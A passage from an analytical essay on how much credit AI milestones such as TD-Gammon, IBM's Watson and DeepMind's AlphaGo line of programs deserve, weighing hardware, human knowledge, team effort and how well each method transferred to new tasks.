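He then gave the self-play network Neurogammon's hand-made features. The resulting program, TD-Gammon 1.0, greatly surpassed both Neurogammon and the network without those features. With the same features, replacing expert games with self-play took the program from a strong intermediate level to one that could win regional tournaments. Adding the features to the self-play network made a similar difference. Self-play therefore doesn't deserve all the credit for the final program, though people sometimes give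 it, and these results don't let us divide the credit neatly. Later versions also had more training, looked two steps ahead, and used a theoretical formula from the 1970s for decisions about doubling the stakes.

Tesauro reports these results against some of the world's best players:

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
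| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Luck with the dice makes a few dozen games weak evidence of skill, so analysis of individual moves is better evidence. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, studied dozens of TD-Gammon's games and judged its sense of position to be "far better than mine". TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by leaving a piece exposed to build a strong point quickly. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it with success, and the old play almost disappeared from tournaments. Since leading experts were learning from TD-Gammon, it is hard to attribute its knowledge to its builder alone.

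TD-Gammon also shows that the usual milestone of being first to beat a champion can be a poor measure of progress. BKG, a hand-engineered program from the 1970s, had already won a short match against the reigning world champion in 1979. Yet the former champion Bill Robertie estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players. By that estimate, it was clearly weaker than TD-Gammon 1.0, even though its win made a more impressive headline.

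### Whether the method or the game deserved the credit

Pollack and Blair (1996) observed in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* that TD-Gammon's method had not yet led to similar breakthroughs elsewhere, even in other games. They suspected that backgammon was unusually easy to learn in this way.

To test this, they left out temporal-difference learning. They started with a small network as champion, with all 3,980 parameters set to zero, and made a challenger by adding random noise to them. The two networks played a few games, in pairs with the same dice rolls so that luck would partly cancel out. If the challenger won clearly enough, they moved the champion's parameters 5% of the way towards the challenger's and repeated the process. Such a small step kept a lucky challenger from replacing a good champion.

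This crude trial and error produced winning challengers more often as the champion improved, which is surprising because most random changes to a good player make it worse. After 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, and Pollack and Blair's best players reached about 45%. The two researchers concluded that temporal-difference learning had been "non-essential" to TD-Gammon's success.

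They argued, plausibly, that a program that learns by playing itself can get stuck in a narrow style that works only against its own weaknesses. Backgammon makes it harder to get stuck because the dice keep producing new positions, draws are impossible, and a lucky roll can turn the game around even quite late. Tesauro had already made some of these points. He added that a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chances of winning only slightly, which makes those chances easier to learn than the win, loss or draw of a chess position.

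But Pollack and Blair's conclusion about the learning method went too far. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), Tesauro tested his 1992 networks, which had used only the raw board, against Pubeval under the same conditions. A network almost identical in design to theirs won 55.7% of its games, and a larger one won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and 40–45% was worth some 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his best result was 41%.

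Tesauro suspected that trial and error had found only simple rules that give each feature a fixed value, such as "exposed pieces are bad". Temporal-difference learning had also found that a feature's value depends on the rest of the position. In his view, even the simple rules can beat a typical human beginner. Both sides are therefore partly right, because a very crude learner could do well at backgammon and the better learning method still made a large difference.

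So a learned system can owe part of its success to the task, and its method may do worse elsewhere even if nobody built in hidden knowledge. By 1995 researchers had encouraging results with the same approach in Othello, chess and Go, but their chess and Go programs were nowhere near champion level. Tesauro expected difficulty in those two games because the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it, and because programs would need an artificial source of variety to replace the dice. AlphaZero mastered both games through self-play in 2017, with far more computing power and a search that guided the learning. TD-Gammon's method didn't transfer well as it stood in 1996, but it would have been wrong to conclude then that learning from self-play couldn't succeed in other games.

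### How Watson answered questions

*Jeopardy!* contestants compete to answer clues on almost any subject. The first to press the buzzer gets to answer, and a wrong answer costs money. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) write in *Building Watson* that IBM chose the show because it wanted a challenge that would rival Deep Blue for public interest and also be relevant to its business.

The team started with a question-answering program that four IBM researchers had developed over six years. It answered about a third of the questions correctly in evaluations at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a standard research competition. After four weeks of adaptation, it got 13% of a sample of *Jeopardy!* clues right. The team eventually replaced nearly everything with a new design called DeepQA, which combined more than 100 techniques.

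DeepQA first analysed the clue to identify the kind of answer required, such as a country or a chess move. It then searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, and collected several hundred candidate answers. For 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. A quick filter removed the weakest candidates, and the system looked for evidence about the rest.

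Many separate programs, called scorers, then rated each candidate. For a clue about who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, the system found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counted matching words rated Ford and Nixon about equally, since both names are in the sentence. Another scorer, which analyzed who did what to whom, rated Nixon higher. Other scorers checked dates and geography, so a man born in 1817 could not be the answer to a clue about 1594.

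Finally, a statistical model used all the scores to rank the answers and estimate how likely the best one was to be right. Watson used this estimate to decide whether to press the buzzer. People wrote the scorers, but the model learned how much each score should count from questions with known answers, so Watson was partly hand-engineered and partly learned.

By 2010, a core team of about 20 people had worked on Watson for three years, and the project's leader later counted "almost four years" to the victory (Ferrucci, 2013). That is roughly 60 to 80 person-years, not counting the university partners or the people who made the system fast enough. The team also ran more than 5,500 experiments, which took about 2,000 processor-hours each on average and 11 million in total. An early version took two hours to answer a question on one processor, so the team spread the work over about 2,500 processor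 cores to cut the time to a few seconds.

Some of the team's work on Watson was useful only for the show. Puzzle categories, such as those where the answers must rhyme, made up 2–3% of clues but needed special treatment because they came five at a time. Watson also needed a strategy for choosing clues and placing bets. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, developed one by simulating games and learning from them. Tesauro could therefore apply his experience with backgammon, although he could not reuse his backgammon program.

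But the show was too varied for the team to hand-code everything. In a sample of 20,000 clues, they found 2,500 different kinds of answer, and the 200 most common kinds covered less than half the clues. Looking the answer up in a curated database worked for fewer than 2% of clues. Ferrucci and colleagues say that no single algorithm dominated, and that each one's effect changed as they added others. They were proudest of their framework for adding new techniques and quickly measuring whether each one helped.

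### From quiz questions to medicine

Watson's builders measured how well it adapted to another task, which is unusual for a milestone system. In 2008 they tried DeepQA on TREC questions, which are simpler than *Jeopardy!* clues, and it got about 35% right. They then spent a few weeks adding components from two systems built for TREC and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions. In 2010 they repeated the experiment with a newer version of DeepQA and a model that also reused what it had learned from *Jeopardy!*.

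| Year | TREC accuracy before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 35% | over 60% |
| 2010 | 51% | 67% |

Both systems that supplied the components scored below 50% on TREC, the task they were designed for. The accuracy before adaptation also rose by 16 points in two years while the team was mainly working on *Jeopardy!*, which suggests that much of that work improved question answering in general. However, "a few weeks" doesn't include the years other people had already spent on the TREC components. TREC also closely resembles *Jeopardy!*, since both require short factual answers that someone has probably written down.

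IBM and much of the public had medicine in mind as the task for Watson. *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) set out a plan to turn DeepQA into a tool to support doctors' decisions. The team had about 5,000 practice questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz competition of the American College of Physicians. A typical question asks which gene's mutations cause a particular hereditary disease. These are essentially *Jeopardy!* clues about medicine, so doing well on them would not show that the system could help with patients.

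Patient records are a different kind of problem. Their lists of conditions often contradict each other, because doctors add entries and rarely delete any. No document states the right treatment for a particular patient, and experts may disagree about it. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that IBM researchers later built to deal with some of these problems. It breaks a case summary into pieces of information and puts questions to Watson to work towards a diagnosis or treatment. Even so, Watson struggled to make sense of medical text in many attempted applications, according to Strickland's *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (2019). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told her that such systems missed ambiguity and subtle clues that a doctor would notice.

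The largest known attempt was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. From 2013, the hospital and IBM developed an adviser to analyse the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients, suggest care and match patients with clinical trials (ITPro, *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*, 2017). The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016. University of Texas auditors counted more than $62.1 million in costs (Becker's Hospital Review, *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*). We can't treat all of that as the cost of adapting the technology, because the auditors also found that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules (The Cancer Letter, 2017).

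IBM did sell another product, Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. After nearly six years of development, its recommendations came entirely from human experts who had laboriously taught it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Watson's original builders had deliberately preferred general components to knowledge collected by hand for one task. The medical product shared the quiz champion's name but relied on such hand-collected knowledge for its treatment advice, so its troubles are an imperfect test of DeepQA. Still, a company with a cheap way to adapt DeepQA would presumably have used it.

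IBM founded its Watson Health division in 2015 and, according to Verdict, spent more than $4 billion on acquisitions for it. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of the business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* lists medical databases, imaging software and reference products among the assets. Several of these had come from the acquisitions rather than the quiz project.

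### What it took to move each system

| System | Work needed for a new task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | New features, weights, opening knowledge and probably new chips | IBM retired the machine |
| TD-Gammon (raw board) | A simulator, a way to encode the board and another training run | Good early results in Othello, but no champion-level chess or Go |
| Watson | New texts and components, and a retrained ranking model | A few weeks for TREC, but years in medicine with disappointing results |

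Deep Blue was clearly the hardest to adapt. Even for a similar board game, a different set of experts would have had to redo most of the chess-specific work. The general idea of searching with an evaluation function transfers, but it was much older than Deep Blue, so the machine deserves little credit for it.

The raw-board version of TD-Gammon needed the least human work, but a researcher could write the rules of another game, start the training and still get a mediocre player. The amount of work needed to adapt a system is only informative if we also know how well the adapted system plays. The low figure for TD-Gammon applies only to the raw-board version, which was about as good as Neurogammon. To repeat what made TD-Gammon a near-champion, someone would also have had to design expert features for the new game.

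The effort needed to adapt Watson from Jeopardy! to a new task depended almost entirely on how similar the two were. It ranged from a few weeks of work to a project that cost tens of millions of dollars and never reached its goal. The TREC experiment was evidence of generality, and better evidence than most milestone systems have. But a hospital that used it to estimate the development time of a medical Watson would have been wrong by several years.

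## AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-size board without a handicap. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

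In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match with Lee began, Brundage (2016) made perhaps the most direct case for discounting a milestone. He argued that observers should adjust for hardware, data and effort before interpreting AlphaGo's success as progress in AI.

### How the program worked

Deep Blue's approach works poorly in Go. A player typically has a hundred or more legal moves, and nobody had written a good evaluation function, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. The strongest programs instead used *Monte Carlo tree search*. They evaluated a position by playing the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, called *rollouts*, and counting the wins. This took them to strong amateur level.

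AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. As Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain, a *policy network* suggests moves, so the search can ignore most of the alternatives, and a *value network* estimates who will win, so it doesn't have to follow every line to the end. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, training took six weeks on 50 GPUs (graphics chips, which also suit neural networks):

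1. For four weeks, the policy network learned to predict the next move in 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It got 57% right.
2. For one week, versions of the policy network played each other, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The improved network won 80% of its games against the one from the first stage.
3. For one week, the value network learned to predict the winner, using 30 million games of self-play.

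To choose a move, the finished program ran many simulations. Each one followed a line of play, favouring moves that had done well in earlier simulations and moves that the policy network rated highly but the search had rarely tried. At a new position, the program combined two estimates with equal weight:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

Here $v$ is the value network's prediction and $z$ is the result of a rollout, both on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, $V$ is −0.3. The program added this number to the record of every move on the path, and then played the move it had chosen most often in the simulations.

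Besides the game records, human knowledge of Go entered AlphaGo's design in two places. One was the networks' input, which included hand-made features. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a forerunner that also used such features. Its network received 36 layers of information about the board, including how many stones a move would capture, how many empty points each group had next to it, and whether a *ladder*, a chase across the board, would succeed. Most of this information follows directly from the rules. The ladder layer adds tactical knowledge, but the team found that it helped only a little.

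The search also used Go-specific engineering. AlphaGo needed to pick rollout moves very quickly, so it used a method based on small local patterns of stones, which took two microseconds per move and matched the human choice 24% of the time. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, report that AlphaGo's search reached about 3 dan with these fast methods and no deep networks. (Amateur dan ranks run from 1 to 7, with the professional ranks above them.) The slides also put the policy network at about 3 dan when it played without search, so neither part was close to professional strength by itself.

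### The case for a discount

Brundage called the victory over Fan Hui impressive, and wanted to lower the estimate of its significance only slightly. Most of his evidence concerned hardware. DeepMind's paper in *Nature* rated the same program on different machines, with two seconds of thinking time per move:

| Machine | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
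| Single | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Single | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional level. In a brief search, Brundage found no rival that used more than about 36 CPUs, though Facebook's darkforest used up to 64 GPUs. He thought the weakest version of AlphaGo in the table would be only slightly ahead of Crazy Stone and Zen, the best of the older programs.

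Brundage applied his idea of several "states of the art" to AlphaGo. Crazy Stone held the record for a small team with a modest machine, while AlphaGo set one for a dozen or more leading researchers with a huge cluster. The difference between their ratings therefore doesn't measure how much the algorithms improved.

He also inferred from the same figures that the whole range of human skill may be fairly narrow, if more hardware can carry one algorithm from amateur to professional level. If DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, the same algorithm might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. The date when a program passes human level therefore depends partly on when someone with enough computing power decides to try.

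He also pointed out that AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of games on KGS, an online Go server, and that nobody could say how much its strength depended on those games until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind did so in 2017.

His argument about effort had two parts, and the first was about expertise. Researchers who knew Go and computer Go well, such as David Silver and Aja Huang (a 6-dan amateur), came up with the idea of using policy and value networks and decided the order of the training stages. The program eventually played far better than they did, but their knowledge had guided the search for a design.

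The second part was the size of the team, which Brundage put at 15 to 20 people, taking the lower figure from a remark by Silver and the higher one from the author list in *Nature*. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* also gives 20. By comparison, one or two people built Darkforest. Brundage reasoned that if we expect a large team of experts to make progress on almost any problem, its success should change our minds less.

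He thought DeepMind would have deserved more credit if, for example, it had achieved the same result by simply applying its existing program DQN to Go. DQN had learned to play dozens of Atari games from the images on the screen, without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or telling it what to look for.

Brundage also conceded that, even after every adjustment, AlphaGo showed that deep reinforcement learning keeps improving with more hardware and data, and that a strong enough team can succeed at a problem with a reputation for great difficulty. He called these "important facts about the world". He also allowed that an idea developed for one game may prove useful far beyond it, but said it was too early to tell whether policy and value networks were such an idea.

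### Which AlphaGo, on which machine

People often attach the largest configuration in the table to the famous matches, but AlphaGo used it in neither. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The Economist reported 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs for the match with Lee, but two months later Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, revealed that AlphaGo had played Lee on TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks. Brundage couldn't have known this in March. DeepMind later gave these figures:

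| Version | Results | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online, then 3–0 against the top-ranked Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |

Brundage's range of ratings is correct, but the gains within it are very uneven. The second GPU added 557 of the 987 points. Going from eight GPUs on one machine to the full cluster of 280 added only 278 points, enough to win about five games in six against the smaller version. The large gain from the second GPU probably reflects a bottleneck. In AlphaGo's forerunner, built by Maddison and colleagues, the search could finish about 7,000 rollouts in the time the network took to evaluate one batch of 128 positions, so with a single GPU, AlphaGo's search may have been left waiting for its networks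 to evaluate positions.

Results on a single machine also weaken the case for giving AlphaGo much less credit because of its hardware. With eight GPUs, the single-machine version was rated 2,890, compared with around 1,900 for Crazy Stone on DeepMind's chart. One machine therefore achieved more than three quarters of the largest AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. Even with one GPU, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by about 280 points.

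Brundage thought the best comparison would be with darkforest on equal hardware, but he had no such results. Tian and Zhu provide a close substitute. They rated darkforest at 5 dan on KGS, about level with Crazy Stone and Zen. Its largest version had eight times as many GPUs as the single-machine AlphaGo but fewer CPUs, and nobody ran the two programs under identical conditions. Still, AlphaGo was so much stronger that better methods must explain much of the difference.

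The cluster mattered more to the achievement than to the advance in methods. Fan Hui's estimated rating was about the same as the single-machine version's, so he would probably have won some games against it. Even against the version running on the cluster, he won two of five informal games with shorter time limits. DeepMind might well have beaten him without the cluster, but not so convincingly.

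Brundage said little about the hardware used for training, where the difference was greater. Darkforest's network played well after about two weeks of training on four GPUs. AlphaGo trained for six weeks on 50 GPUs, which is nearly 40 times as many GPU-days, though the chips may not have been equally fast. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) calls both the design effort and the computing unprecedented, and gives a much higher figure of thousands of TPUs over months. That figure doesn't match DeepMind's slides for the version that beat Fan Hui, and sounds more like the later AlphaZero.

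### What the rivals had in common with AlphaGo

The rivals' papers also help test how much to discount AlphaGo's credit for its use of human data. Tian and Zhu trained darkforest on the public KGS archive of about 170,000 games and on a collection of professional games that anyone could buy. Human game records were available to everyone, so they can't explain why AlphaGo was so much stronger than darkforest. They matter more to the question of whether the method would work in a field without such records.

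The rivals nearly matched AlphaGo at the first stage of training. In their announcements, DeepMind's leaders compared the policy network's 57% accuracy with a previous record of 44%, which two people at the University of Edinburgh had set in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014). But AlphaGo's forerunner, built by Maddison and colleagues, had reached 55% in the same month as that paper, and darkforest's network, also built by two people, reached 57.1% on four GPUs. By 2015, predicting human moves evidently didn't require a large team or a huge computer.

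AlphaGo's advantage must therefore have come mostly from the later steps, in which DeepMind improved the policy network through self-play, trained a value network, and combined both with a fast search. The value network in particular needed a great many games, which DeepMind produced with computing power. Reducing AlphaGo's credit once for its computing power and again for its 30 million self-play games would count the same input twice.

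Making the parts work together also took skill. Tian and Zhu tried to copy AlphaGo's fast rollout method, and their version predicted human moves slightly more often than the original. But in their program, this version played worse than the rule-based method from an older open-source program. They concluded that a few critical moves matter much more than the average move. This supports Brundage's view that expert effort was important, since the published description wasn't enough for another capable team to get the same benefit.

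Brundage gave AlphaGo too much credit when he wrote that, without any tree search, it outperformed all existing programs that used tree search. A 3-dan network would have been weaker than Crazy Stone, Zen and darkforest, which all played at around 5 dan.

### Hassabis's claim of generality

In *AlphaGo* (2016), published before Brundage's essay, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the most significant thing about the program was that it "isn't just an 'expert' system built with hand-crafted rules". He said it had used general machine-learning techniques to work out how to win, and he hoped that these would one day help with problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases. By Brundage's account, Hassabis also argued at an AI conference that AlphaGo represented more general progress than Deep Blue.

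In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who built the champion checkers program Chinook, similarly called DeepMind's approach "a huge leap forward" and said it was simpler and more comprehensive than earlier ones.

Brundage answered that the contrast with Deep Blue was too simple, because AlphaGo's search contained hand-crafted features. DeepMind later confirmed that the networks had some too. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) acknowledge "a small number of hand-engineered features" in the input of earlier versions. The word "just" in Hassabis's statement was therefore a meaningful qualification.

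However, Deep Blue's hand-made features evaluated the position, whereas AlphaGo's mostly described what was on the board, and the program learned through training which positions were good. Replacing that description for another board game would take much less work than replacing Deep Blue's thousands of judgments about chess. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make the related point that AlphaGo's features require no extra work when the program plays another match of Go, but could matter when someone adapts the method to another game.

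Hassabis was therefore right about the comparison with Deep Blue. His hopes for climate and medicine were more speculative. AlphaGo could play millions of practice games because a computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly and tell who has won, but nobody can repeat a patient's treatment a million times to see which version works. AlphaGo could also only play Go. Brundage pointed out that researchers were making progress on general methods for building narrow systems, which was different from building general systems.

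### Surprise, method and later evidence

The argument from effort is easiest to assess when written as an update of beliefs. Suppose we are unsure whether AlphaGo's methods were a large advance or a small one. After the win,

$$\frac{P(\text{large} \mid \text{win})}{P(\text{small} \mid \text{win})} = \frac{P(\text{large})}{P(\text{small})} \times \frac{P(\text{win} \mid \text{large})}{P(\text{win} \mid \text{small})}$$

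Suppose a large advance in methods and a small one start out equally likely. In an invented example, a small team might have a 40% chance of winning with a large advance and a 4% chance with a small one. A win would then make a large advance ten times as likely as a small one. A big, well-equipped team might have chances of 80% and 40%, so the same win would make a large advance only twice as likely. Brundage's conclusion follows if a big team could have won without much better methods.

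That step is doubtful because nobody had developed the older methods with 20 people and a large cluster, so there is no direct evidence of how far they would have got. A big team may also succeed because it invents a better method, in which case its size helps explain the advance but doesn't make it smaller.

Team size is more clearly relevant to how surprising the win was. Some experts, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected such a win to take another decade. But Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved one form of poker, had told Brundage a year earlier that it would take five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about one year too early. Small teams had produced that trend, so a forecaster should expect a sudden, much larger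 effort to beat it and be less surprised when it does.

However, the number of people who built the value networks is irrelevant to whether the networks improve a Go program. DeepMind's ablations showed that the program was stronger with them than without them, as Brundage acknowledged. Effort should lower the credit for generality only if people would have to repeat it for the next task. AlphaGo's team put some of its effort into a training method that transfers to other games and some into collecting patterns of Go stones, and only the latter should lower that credit.

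The DQN comparison also mixes credit for generality with credit for a new method. If unmodified DQN had beaten Fan Hui, that would have been remarkable evidence that an existing method carried over to new tasks, and Brundage was right that it would have shown more generality than AlphaGo did. But there would have been no new method to credit, whereas AlphaGo introduced a new way to combine learning with search.

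He also said in advance what should change his mind. A win against Lee would raise his confidence that deep reinforcement learning could scale up, and success through self-play alone or in other games would raise his estimate of how general the methods were. All of these happened within two years, so his caution about generality justified waiting for evidence but not expecting that the methods wouldn't transfer.

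Later evidence also counted against heavily discounting AlphaGo's achievement because of its hardware. Brundage had extrapolated from DeepMind's scaling figures and suggested that more hardware or thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee's level. The version that played Lee was nearly 600 Elo points stronger than the one that beat Fan Hui. By a rough conversion used by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, its 48 TPUs were equivalent to about 580 GPUs, a little over three times the computing power of the earlier machine. If strength rose with hardware at the rate shown in the *Nature* figures between 64 and 280 GPUs, the extra hardware would explain about a third of the gain. Master, a later version, was another 1,100 points stronger and, by DeepMind's estimate, used a tenth of the computing power.

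By 2019 even a single developer could build a very strong Go program. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained his program KataGo for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, which had trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu started from AlphaZero's published method, and part of the reduction in computation came from techniques specific to Go. Being first had taken a large team and a great deal of hardware, but later developers did not need most of those resources.

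## From AlphaGo Zero to MuZero: removing human knowledge

In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo, without human games. Its successors, AlphaZero and MuZero, used even less human knowledge. Together, the three systems come close to an ablation of human knowledge in a milestone system, although DeepMind usually changed other things at the same time.

| | AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | AlphaZero (December 2017) | MuZero (November 2019) |
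|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Human games, hand-made features, rollouts | Board symmetries, search settings tuned for Go | The rules, when planning moves |
| Kept | Tree search, rules, board grid, board symmetries | Tree search, rules, board grid | Tree search, grid-shaped network, a simulator for the moves actually played |
| Strength | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11 | Beat the champion chess and shogi programs, and a three-day AlphaGo Zero | Equalled AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a record on Atari |
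| Training | 4.9 million games in 3 days, or 29 million in 40 days | 5,000 TPUs playing for 9 hours (chess), 12 (shogi) or 34 (Go) | 1 million training steps per game, taking 12 hours for an Atari game |
| Range | Go | Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) | The same three and 57 Atari games |

### AlphaGo Zero and the human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and its only input was the current and recent positions of the stones on the board. It replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks with one network that had two outputs.

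It also used its search in a new way. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had trained its policy network without searching. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that learned from its own searches:

1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. The search looks ahead, so the moves it favours are usually better than the network's first guesses. The program records the search's preferences as a set of probabilities, $\pi$.
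3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities $p$ get closer to $\pi$ and its predicted result $v$ gets closer to $z$.
5. The improved network guides the searches in the next games.

In symbols, training reduces

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small, to make it less likely to memorise particular games. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance and the search, after looking ahead, gives it 60%. Training raises the network's 10%, and the next search of a similar position starts from a better estimate.

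After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After three days, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none, using four TPUs while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

Human knowledge does not seem to have been the main thing holding AlphaGo back. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. Its rating of 4,858 already included 1,119 of the 1,446 points of improvement. Removing the human knowledge accounts for roughly the other 327, if nothing else important differed between the two programs.

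Better network design seems to have improved the program's play much more. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games. A design borrowed from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. These gains had little to do with whether the program had seen human games.

Learning without human games matters more for applying the method elsewhere, because a method that doesn't need expert records can, at least in principle, work on problems that have none. The same team also trained a copy of the network only to imitate human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero still beat it within a day of training.

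AlphaGo Zero needed a great deal of computing in place of human games. The often-quoted four TPUs were for playing matches, not for training. If a game takes about 200 moves and each search takes 0.4 seconds, 4.9 million games add up to about 12 years of thinking time. Finishing them in three days meant running the equivalent of 1,500 copies of the program at once. For earlier versions of AlphaGo, expert players' games had in effect replaced some of that computing.

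### AlphaZero and generality

Silver and colleagues also listed the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero still contained, which they said someone would have to replace for another game. It consists of the rules, a scoring system that computers can apply to unfinished positions, the 19×19 grid, and the symmetries of Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero could turn every position into eight training examples.

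Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward. For AlphaZero, DeepMind stopped using symmetry in all three games, including Go. It also stopped tuning the search separately for each game, except for the random noise added to move probabilities so that the program tries unusual moves. The amount of noise still depended on how many legal moves the game typically allows.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. These games were a fair test of whether the method would work beyond Go. Silver and colleagues explain that the networks suit Go unusually well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points. In chess, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and castling differs between the kingside and queenside.

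*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. Some earlier programs could play many games, but they were comparatively weak. The textbook also says that AlphaZero slightly outperforms AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries of Go, but this is true only of the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which AlphaZero beat by 60 games to 40. DeepMind did not repeat AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

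AlphaZero also played more training games of Go, 21 million with 800 simulations per move, while the AlphaGo Zero version trained for three days played 4.9 million with 1,600. If the games were about equally long, AlphaZero did roughly twice as much searching during training. Dropping the symmetries may therefore have made learning less efficient, and the extra computation may have made up for it.

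This helps explain an odd result in the accounting study by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. They compared DeepMind's Go programs on playing strength, computing, and the skill of the human players each had learned from. Only AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero were on the Pareto front. AlphaZero was not, though they could only partly estimate its rating. They still considered it a breakthrough because of its "generality".

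I think they were right, but their front could not have shown it. All three measures concerned Go, so success in chess and shogi did not affect the result. Comparing the total resources needed to play all three games would have favored AlphaZero more. Even then, it isn't obvious how much generality AlphaZero added and how much it only demonstrated. AlphaGo Zero already used little knowledge specific to Go, so most of the generality was probably present in October 2017 but untested.

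The study also left domain knowledge out of the comparison because DeepMind had only partly reported it. DeepMind's lists are unusually clear about what people built in, but they omit how much work each item took and how much weaker the program would be without it.

### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the slate was far from blank. Marcus, a psychologist, treats cognition as depending on built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would get nearly everything from experience.

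AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had plenty of the other three. Programmers supplied the tree search, the grid of the board and the rules. They also chose *convolution*, a network design that applies the same pattern detector at every point on the board, so that a shape learned in one corner is recognisable in another. They also decided to use symmetries in Go but not in chess. Most of AlphaGo Zero's 17 authors, including Fan Hui, knew Go well.

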